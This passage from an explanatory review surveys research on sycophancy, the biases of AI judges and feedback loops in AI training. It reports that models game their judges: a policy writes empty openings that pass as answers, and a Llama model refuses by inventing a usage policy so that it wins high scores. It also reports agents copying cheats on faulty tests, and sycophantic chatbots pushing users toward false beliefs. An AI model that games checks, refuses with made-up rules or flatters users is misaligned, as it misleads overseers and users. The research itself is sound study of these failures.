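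But the experiments had no neutral condition. Participants compared an AI that took their side with one that criticized them, so some of the difference may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. A tactful answer that weighed both sides might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so the supportive AI may sometimes have been right. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but their participants had less at stake.

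### Sales, votes and attention

A company can also train a model on the reactions of people it hopes to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. An AI model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the writing models on the version that most of the audience preferred. In some runs, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

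Training made the messages more popular and often less honest, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product information did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. The audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the original information, so invented details went unpenalised. El and Zou point out that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise such inventions.

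The increases in dishonesty are less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. When the researchers ran the same AI check three times on the untrained model, it flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of pitches, so the rise could easily be noise. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the training run with that much more disinformation raised vote share by only 2.4 percentage points.

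The clearest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became more popular. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results suggest that training for popularity can make messages less truthful, but messages did not consistently become less truthful as they became more popular.

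The gains in popularity carried over to real people. In a test of sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. A company may therefore be able to train a more persuasive model using simulated customer reactions alone.

### Would it help to wait before asking?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user later discovers the truth. Someone whose chatbot falsely confirms a flight may click thumbs-up straight away, but will be dissatisfied after learning the truth at the airport.

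Even so, adding a later rating might not be enough. Suppose 80% of users approve of the false confirmation at first and 5% approve after learning the truth, while 30% approve of an honest report of the error at first and 70% approve later. If the developer adds up all the approvals, the honest report scores higher only when more than 77% of users respond to the later request. If the later rating replaces the first, the honest report scores higher however few users respond, as long as they are typical. But the developer would then have far less data to train on, and would lose the immediate signal even where it is useful.

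Waiting to collect feedback helps much less when users never find out that the advice was bad. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice after a quarrel may lose a friend and never connect the loss to the chatbot. Participants in the live conversations described the sycophantic AI as objective or unbiased about as often (7% of written comments) as they did the critical one (8%). If they still saw the sycophantic AI that way months later, a survey of long-term satisfaction would reward it again.

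Companies might also measure long-term results by how often people come back, which could make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more willing to return. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This is only a correlation, and delusional people may talk for longer anyway, but it suggests that heavy use can be a sign of harm.

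Rewarding a model for satisfaction over a long period also gives it more opportunity to influence the user who rates it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for this kind of training improve. But when they trained over as many as ten exchanges, the process was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. It may be safer to measure results that the conversation cannot alter, such as whether the ticket exists, or to ask users for a rating only after they have seen the outcome.

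Any such measure would also have to fit a company's release schedule. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, feedback that took six months to arrive would be about a version the company had already replaced at least twice.

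## What errors do AI judges bring?

AI judges give feedback within seconds and cost far less than people. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five language models from 2026 compare pairs of answers. A thousand comparisons cost between $0.31 and $7.28, compared with at least $1,000 for human raters. The models were also fairly consistent, repeating 91% to 98% of their verdicts when the researchers sent the same everyday requests twice.

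Developers can also give an AI judge written instructions on what to reward, and can change all its later verdicts by editing a sentence in them. Human raters need time to learn new guidelines and may interpret them differently from one another.

### From verdict to reward

The simplest judges answer yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that read a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then decide whether the response matches the reference. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Unlike a rigid automatic check, such a judge can recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer.

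If there is no reference answer, the judge can give a score instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges that rate responses from 0 to 9. To tell similar responses apart, they weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it:

reward = sum over all scores of (score × probability of that score).

A judge that puts 60% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 10% on a 5 therefore gives a reward of 7.1.

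The training algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the average reward for that prompt's responses from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. This can make a tiny preference count as much as a large one. Suppose four of eight responses agree with the user and score 7.1, while the other four correct the user and score 7.0. Each agreeing response then counts as +1 and each correction as −1, the same as if the scores had been 9 and 5. A bias too small to change a judge's verdicts can therefore still affect training.

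### Order, length and tone

Early AI judges often changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Lukassen and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that changed after a swap, then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the same request. Order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026.

The order of the answers still affects some recent models' verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (Lukassen et al., 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. *BayesJudge* also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These cost about 37 times less than the language models of 2026, but order affected all eight, and several favored whichever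 answer most people supposedly preferred.

Order matters most in close calls. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of pairs where order didn't change their own verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where it did, which is about chance.

These studies measured order effects only in evaluation. In training, such effects should act mostly as noise if developers shuffle the answers, because the model being trained can't control where its response appears. Developers can also have the AI judge compare the answers in both orders and average the two verdicts.

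A judge's bias about length is more dangerous because a policy can control the length of its responses. Older judges often favoured long answers, but newer ones seem to have the opposite bias. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 rejected it too often, even though they were instructed to ignore length. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed this, because a judge that penalised padding would have looked accurate. AI judges may also rely heavily on word count. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

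Tone had a larger effect. When the researchers had another model rewrite the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the language models of 2026 were similarly sensitive. But the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested length and tone only in evaluation, not in training. A policy trained against these judges would presumably learn to avoid padding and emotion, which is less harmful than learning to add them. But the judges also tended to give lower scores to answers with citations. The citations in this test were fake, so the lower scores were reasonable, but a judge that also marks down real citations could teach a policy to leave out its sources.

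### Favouring their own answers

AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, which is reasonable when those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate merit from bias. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

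Both figures are possible because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, it can choose its own answer every time and still be correct 96% of the time. Its bias then does the most harm on the few questions it got wrong. Chen and colleagues found that writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

Objective criteria don't remove self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and compared their verdicts with the real results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passed if GPT-5 had written the program. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so this is a ratio of small numbers. For ten of the other eleven judges, the ratio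 was between 0.8 and 2.2. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, while some models were harsher on their own answers.

Hiding the names of the models does little to stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

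An AI judge may accept mistakes that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without reference answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because that judge may still make similar mistakes to the model it marks.

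Other studies have found little favouritism. In *AgentLens* (2026), which compared coding agents, switching the judge between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 moved scores by about 4% of the possible range. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the three judges slightly favoured their own model family and the third was slightly harsher on it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference. All these measurements come from evaluation, so they don't show how much a judge's favouritism would change a model trained on its verdicts.

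### Wrong answers that pass

More serious errors have appeared during training. In one run, Zhao and colleagues noticed that the policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking these openings as matches for the reference answer.

The researchers then tried ten responses that contained no answer on a range of judges. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B marked "Thought process:" correct 91% of the time, and GPT-4o marked "Let's solve this problem step by step." correct 54% of the time. On harder problems, Claude 4 Sonnet marked a single blank space correct 58% of the time. These models are now old, and the failed training run used only Qwen2.5-72B as its judge.

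Qwen2.5-72B had seemed reliable by the usual test, since its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.88. But such tests miss responses that models rarely write until training rewards them. The error was easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge, and the new judge almost never passed the phrases they tested.

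Plausible wrong answers are harder to catch, especially when the judge could not have answered the question itself. Chen and colleagues found that models that did better at a task also tended to judge it more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a perfect model scores only 80%. Weaker models often score higher than they should, because the judge gives them credit for mistakes it shares.

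*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed that a policy can learn to exploit this kind of error. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the model more likely to give answers that passed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct one, training did not inflate the judge's pass rate, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

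The amount a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (share of wrong answers × rate at which they pass) − (share of right answers × rate at which they fail).

An AI judge can overstate a policy's accuracy most on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points, compared with at most 5 points if it is right 95% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between their judged and actual accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

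The judge could solve most of these problems, so its errors did not come mainly from inability. It passed 72% of wrong answers when Zhou asked it to recompute the answer while looking at the policy's, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Using this second method as the reward in training also prevented the inflation. Committing to an answer first is less obviously useful for judging an essay or personal advice, where two good answers can differ.

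Liu and colleagues studied more open-ended tasks. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the ideal judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train several policies. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising as the policies trained, while the large judge's scores began to fall, as in the earlier experiments on over-optimisation.

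Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also received high scores from the large judge. But one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then assessing its own refusal as appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The researchers had already added a rule to the judging instructions to prevent responses designed to win high scores. A model can therefore learn to exploit weaknesses in a judge much larger than itself.

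### When judges make the same mistakes

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the three judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they make the same errors on half the questions and independent errors on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

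Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth using the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

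The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Nine judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.46.

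Larger studies of question answering have found similar patterns. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the rates were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

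Two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, models that all answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. But Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a test on job applications, where they compared models' ratings with people's ratings instead of an answer key.

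Zhou's experiment shows that shared errors also matter in training. After the policy had trained against its own judgements, judges from two other families passed more of its wrong answers than before. A panel that required unanimous approval from judges of three families still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Training against the panel didn't solve the problem either. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote weakened self-preference, but it cannot correct an error that most of the panel makes.

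### Can a student outgrow its supervisor's errors?

A model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original demonstration, published by Burns and colleagues in 2023. A GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

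Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Each supervisor was smaller than its student but had already learned the task from correct labels.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

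The student ended up 3.3 points above its supervisor. Correct labels would have put it 7.1 points above, so it achieved 46% of the possible gain. It did this partly by relying on what it already knew. Of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 72% correctly. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. If models' mistakes keep growing more alike, future students may gain less.

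The student copies the errors it can learn to predict. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the student surpasses its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the best supervisor for a particular student need not be the most accurate one. For example, one supervisor might mislabel 20% of answers at random, while another mislabels only 10%, but always in favour of answers that agree with the user. A capable student could easily learn the second supervisor's bias, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

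Later work has improved the method but not removed its limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors usually still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confident but wrong labels do the most damage when the data changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors whose labels are systematically biased, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This could reinforce the bias if the student has become confident in it.

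In most of these experiments, the student learns from labels on a fixed set of examples, so it cannot search for the supervisor's errors, as a policy in reinforcement learning can. The policies that Zhou and Liu and colleagues trained became better at getting the judge's approval without becoming better at the task. Success at weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore limited evidence that a weak judge can safely supply rewards.

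### AI judges compared with human raters

AI judges make fewer random errors than people, but polling several AI judges corrects fewer errors than polling several people. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the votes of nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison probably overstates the human advantage, because the human votes came from the same pool that defined the right answers. It also treats raters as interchangeable, which hides any mistakes that one person makes consistently.

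People and AI judges also make mistakes on different kinds of answers. A human rater would be very unlikely to accept a blank space as the solution to a maths problem. But a rater with three minutes may not have time to solve the problem, while an AI judge can work out its own answer before judging each response.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove human biases. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy learns the judge's approximation of human values. If the judge learned from raters who preferred answers that agreed with them, it may pass that preference on to the policy.

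Written rules can reduce such a bias without new comparisons, as asking for truthful answers did with Claude 2's reward model. The evidence that rules can remove a bias entirely is weaker. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, and order barely affected the models of 2026. But it still affected the typed decision models, which had the same instructions, so the rule alone was not enough to remove the bias.

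Rules probably work best when they leave little to interpretation. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. An instruction to be "supportive", for example, leaves the judge to decide whether being supportive includes telling users they are wrong.

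## Does a sycophantic AI make the feedback itself worse?

A sycophantic AI judge told to reward supportive answers may reward agreement instead. Training on its verdicts would make the next model more sycophantic, and that model might become the next judge. Sycophancy can also re-enter the feedback when developers train new models on text or labels from earlier ones, when raters ask an agreeable assistant for help, and when AI agents that check one another's work agree on the same mistake.

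### When errors would compound

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Let b be the bias towards agreement in the feedback for one generation of models, measured as a lead in Bradley-Terry points. Each generation adds a fresh human bias h and inherits a fraction r of the previous bias:

next b = h + r × b.

Suppose h is 0.4, so that raters on their own pick an agreeing response over an equally good correction about 60% of the time. If r is 0.5, the bias rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and settles at h / (1 − r), or 0.8, where raters pick the agreeing response 69% of the time. If r is 0.9, the bias settles at 4, and they pick it 98% of the time. If r is 1, the bias rises by 0.4 with every generation, without limit.

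The value of r also determines whether developers can repair the damage later. If they eliminated new human bias, the inherited bias would halve each generation at an r of 0.5 but would never fade at an r of 1.

An h of 0.4 is plausible but probably too high. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how far the responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. Without the ties, the lead is log(35.5 / 24.9), or 0.35 points. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and 0.10 for Community Alignment. But many of these users were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters still favoured agreement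 by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly favoured disagreement in Community Alignment.

Estimating r is harder. The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that inherited bias adds to fresh bias. If developers replaced half of the human labels with labels from an AI judge that copied the last generation's bias exactly, the combined bias would be roughly the average of the human and AI biases. If both were 0.4, it would stay at 0.4. Errors compound only if people add their own bias to the AI's or each generation exaggerates the bias it inherits.

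Optimisation can exaggerate a bias in the feedback. In the earlier example of amplification, training at a pressure of k moved the log-odds of agreement by k times the reward's lead. At a pressure of 5, a bias of 0.4 in the feedback therefore shifts the model's log-odds by 2. If only a fifth of that shift gets into the next round of feedback, r is already 5 × 0.2, or 1.

Public models show no clear sign of a runaway loop. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared flattery and agreement across models over time and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy. However, the Stanford researchers mentioned earlier found that agreement with users had increased. Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy, so a flat trend could conceal a loop that they keep correcting.

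### Judges that defer

Some AI judges favour sycophantic answers more than people do. In a test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose exaggerated agreement about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models in the same study were close to the human rate. These AI judges are now old, but the comparison shows that replacing human raters with an AI judge can add a bias that the raters did not have.

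A user's opinion can also mislead a judge that would otherwise get the answer right. Fein and colleagues took only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five reward models then favored the user's answer on 24% to 63% of the questions. The worst, an older model, also seems to have made errors that favoring the user doesn't explain. When the user suggested the right answer, the model preferred it only 60% of the time, although it had ranked that answer first when the user suggested nothing.

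Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A simpler way to lower r would be to hide the user's suggestion from the judge, which on these questions would restore the right ranking by construction. But the question is often about the user's opinion, as with the shop owner's theory about prices, and a judge can't assess the answer without reading that opinion.

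AI judges may also change their verdicts when somebody disagrees. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compare 100 pairs of responses. Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when they repeated the request, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. When they argued for the response the judge had rejected, 49% changed, rising to 74% when they said that experts disagreed with the verdict. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them.

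A second test casts doubt on whether this is deference. In it, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so they often argued for the one the judge had already picked. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges ended up favoring the response the researchers had argued for no more than they did after a neutral request. The arguments seem to have changed verdicts without steering them toward that response. If so, such arguments would add mostly noise to the feedback, and noise is less likely to compound than a consistent bias.

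How a disagreement is presented to a model also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a different answer with another model's full reasoning. The models gave up 45% of their right answers on average when this came as an objection from the user, and 31% when they were asked to judge the two answers side by side. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80% and 43%. Only GPT-4o mini was more easily persuaded as a judge. When the user told the models what the answer "should be" without giving reasons, they gave up 76% of their right answers.

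Most AI judges in training compare or score answers without discussion, so they should avoid the worst of this. The risk is greater when judges debate one another or a person can question their verdicts. In those cases, showing the judge the disputed answers side by side in a new session would lower r.

To test whether a judge's bias reaches the model it trains, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded validating users' views, and those for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used an AI judge with each set of instructions to train a copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For each value, they also trained another copy with instructions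 that favoured its opposite.

After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of responses, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite values. Agreement was higher with the value than with its opposite in all 20 cases, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 at the end. But a copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 percentage points. The researchers had also searched for values likely to produce this effect, whereas 20 values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. An AI's idea of supportiveness can make another model more sycophantic, but the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident.

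### Models trained on earlier models' answers

A model can also inherit sycophancy from the models that write its training data, as OLMo 3 did from Qwen3-32B. That result depended on the contrast between Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses, and the much less sycophantic model that wrote the rejected ones, so developers can change r a great deal by choosing different models.

This example also shows the limits of the formula, because even a mildly sycophantic model could pass on a strong bias if developers paired its responses with those of a model that was almost never sycophantic.

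The OLMo 3 and Llama experiments each cover one generation, so they do not test the argument that sycophancy would build up over several. That argument depends on each model passing on enough of the sycophancy it inherited. Students in the weak-to-strong experiments did not copy all of their supervisors' errors, but a consistent preference for agreement seems more likely to be passed on than random mistakes. Fresh human judgements and problems with known solutions should lower r because they do not depend on what the previous model preferred.

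### Raters who ask an AI for help

Human judgements are less independent when raters see an AI's opinion first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd-workers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions about subjects such as vaccines. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. These workers felt more confident than those without suggestions, but were no faster. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since they did not fail basic checks of understanding significantly more often.

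When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key for language models, the models scored significantly higher. A developer who saw only those scores might conclude that the models had improved at the task, when the answer key had moved closer to the answers the models already gave.

People also find it hard to adjust to an assistant's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had labelled. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how they handled the next seven. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of its errors in place. A simple way to lower r, described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), is to show annotators the AI's label only after they have made their own judgement.

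These studies concern labelling tasks, and none tested how a sycophantic assistant affects ratings of AI answers. The most likely harm is that the assistant would fail to correct raters' mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters initially prefer a response that flatters the user. An honest assistant that changed the minds of a third of them would reduce this to 40%, reversing the majority. A sycophantic assistant would agree with each rater's first impression and leave the figure at 60%.

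An assistant that remembers its user may be even more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. All the profiles were synthetic.

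### How agreement can change a person's beliefs

Using an agreeable assistant for a long time could also change what a rater believes. Two papers from 2026 model this process for chatbot users in general, although neither studies raters or training.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who draws perfectly rational conclusions from evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses its examples impartially. The user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot gives an example that the hypothesis predicts. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses the user might state and the examples the chatbot might give,

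belief in a hypothesis after the example = belief in it before.

On average, these users get no closer to the truth, because the examples come from their own guesses. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit one guess, and so grows more confident in it.

To test this, the researchers asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. When GPT-5.1 chose the next examples without special instructions, 5.9% of people found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When people saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 57 points. When GPT-5.1 was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found it. The ordinary model's choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than flattery did.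 The model may have chosen examples that fit people's guesses because of how it approached the task, rather than because raters had approved of such behavior in training.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer conversation. A user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one of the two claims, more often the one they currently think is likelier. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, making it up if necessary.

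Each reply shifts a trusting user's odds on the false claim by a factor of 1.5, up or down. Twelve more replies for the claim than against it are enough to make the user 99% sure of it. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, about half of the simulated users became that sure. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users did than with an impartial chatbot.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped but did not solve the problem. An impartial chatbot offers evidence for the false claim 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so 64% of the time, because it has two pieces of evidence to choose from and the chance that at least one favours the false claim is 1 − 0.6². Warning users about sycophancy also helped. But when no more than half of the replies were sycophantic, forewarned users were still more likely to become certain of the false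 claim than users of an impartial chatbot. When more than half were sycophantic, forewarned users tended to notice the pattern and stop trusting the chatbot.

If raters respond in the same way, an agreeable assistant would make them more confident in what they already believe. Their opinions might balance out across a dataset, but a reward model could still learn to agree with whoever is asking, as in the earlier example about nuclear power. This is especially likely if raters judge answers to their own prompts. Neither paper examines whether the change in users' beliefs leads to worse training data, so that link remains an inference.

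### Agents that copy one another

AI agents often work in teams and read one another's work, so a mistake by one can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose designs and predictions were recorded in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, though about 80% came from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade code written specially to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

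Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating varied greatly by model, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Many agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Rejection did not stop the cheating, perhaps because the record also showed agents how to cheat. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated.

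The agents that copied the cheat were the ones writing programs, while the reviewer nearly always caught it. Training on the reviewer's verdicts would therefore have discouraged cheating, while training on the faulty test would have rewarded it. The experiments do not show whether several reviewers would persuade one another to make the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that structured debate can substantially change AI judges' decisions, but warns that the deliberation itself may not be the cause.

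Cheating also spread without an acceptance label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' programs, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first of two problems, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

According to tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. No one planted a cheat, but one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, so the group never fully converged on cheating.

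Vaid's experiments concern conformity rather than sycophancy, since there was no user to please. They involved no training, and the models' behaviour depended largely on what was in the conversation. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Training a model on the accepted cheats could make the habit permanent, but Vaid leaves that question open.

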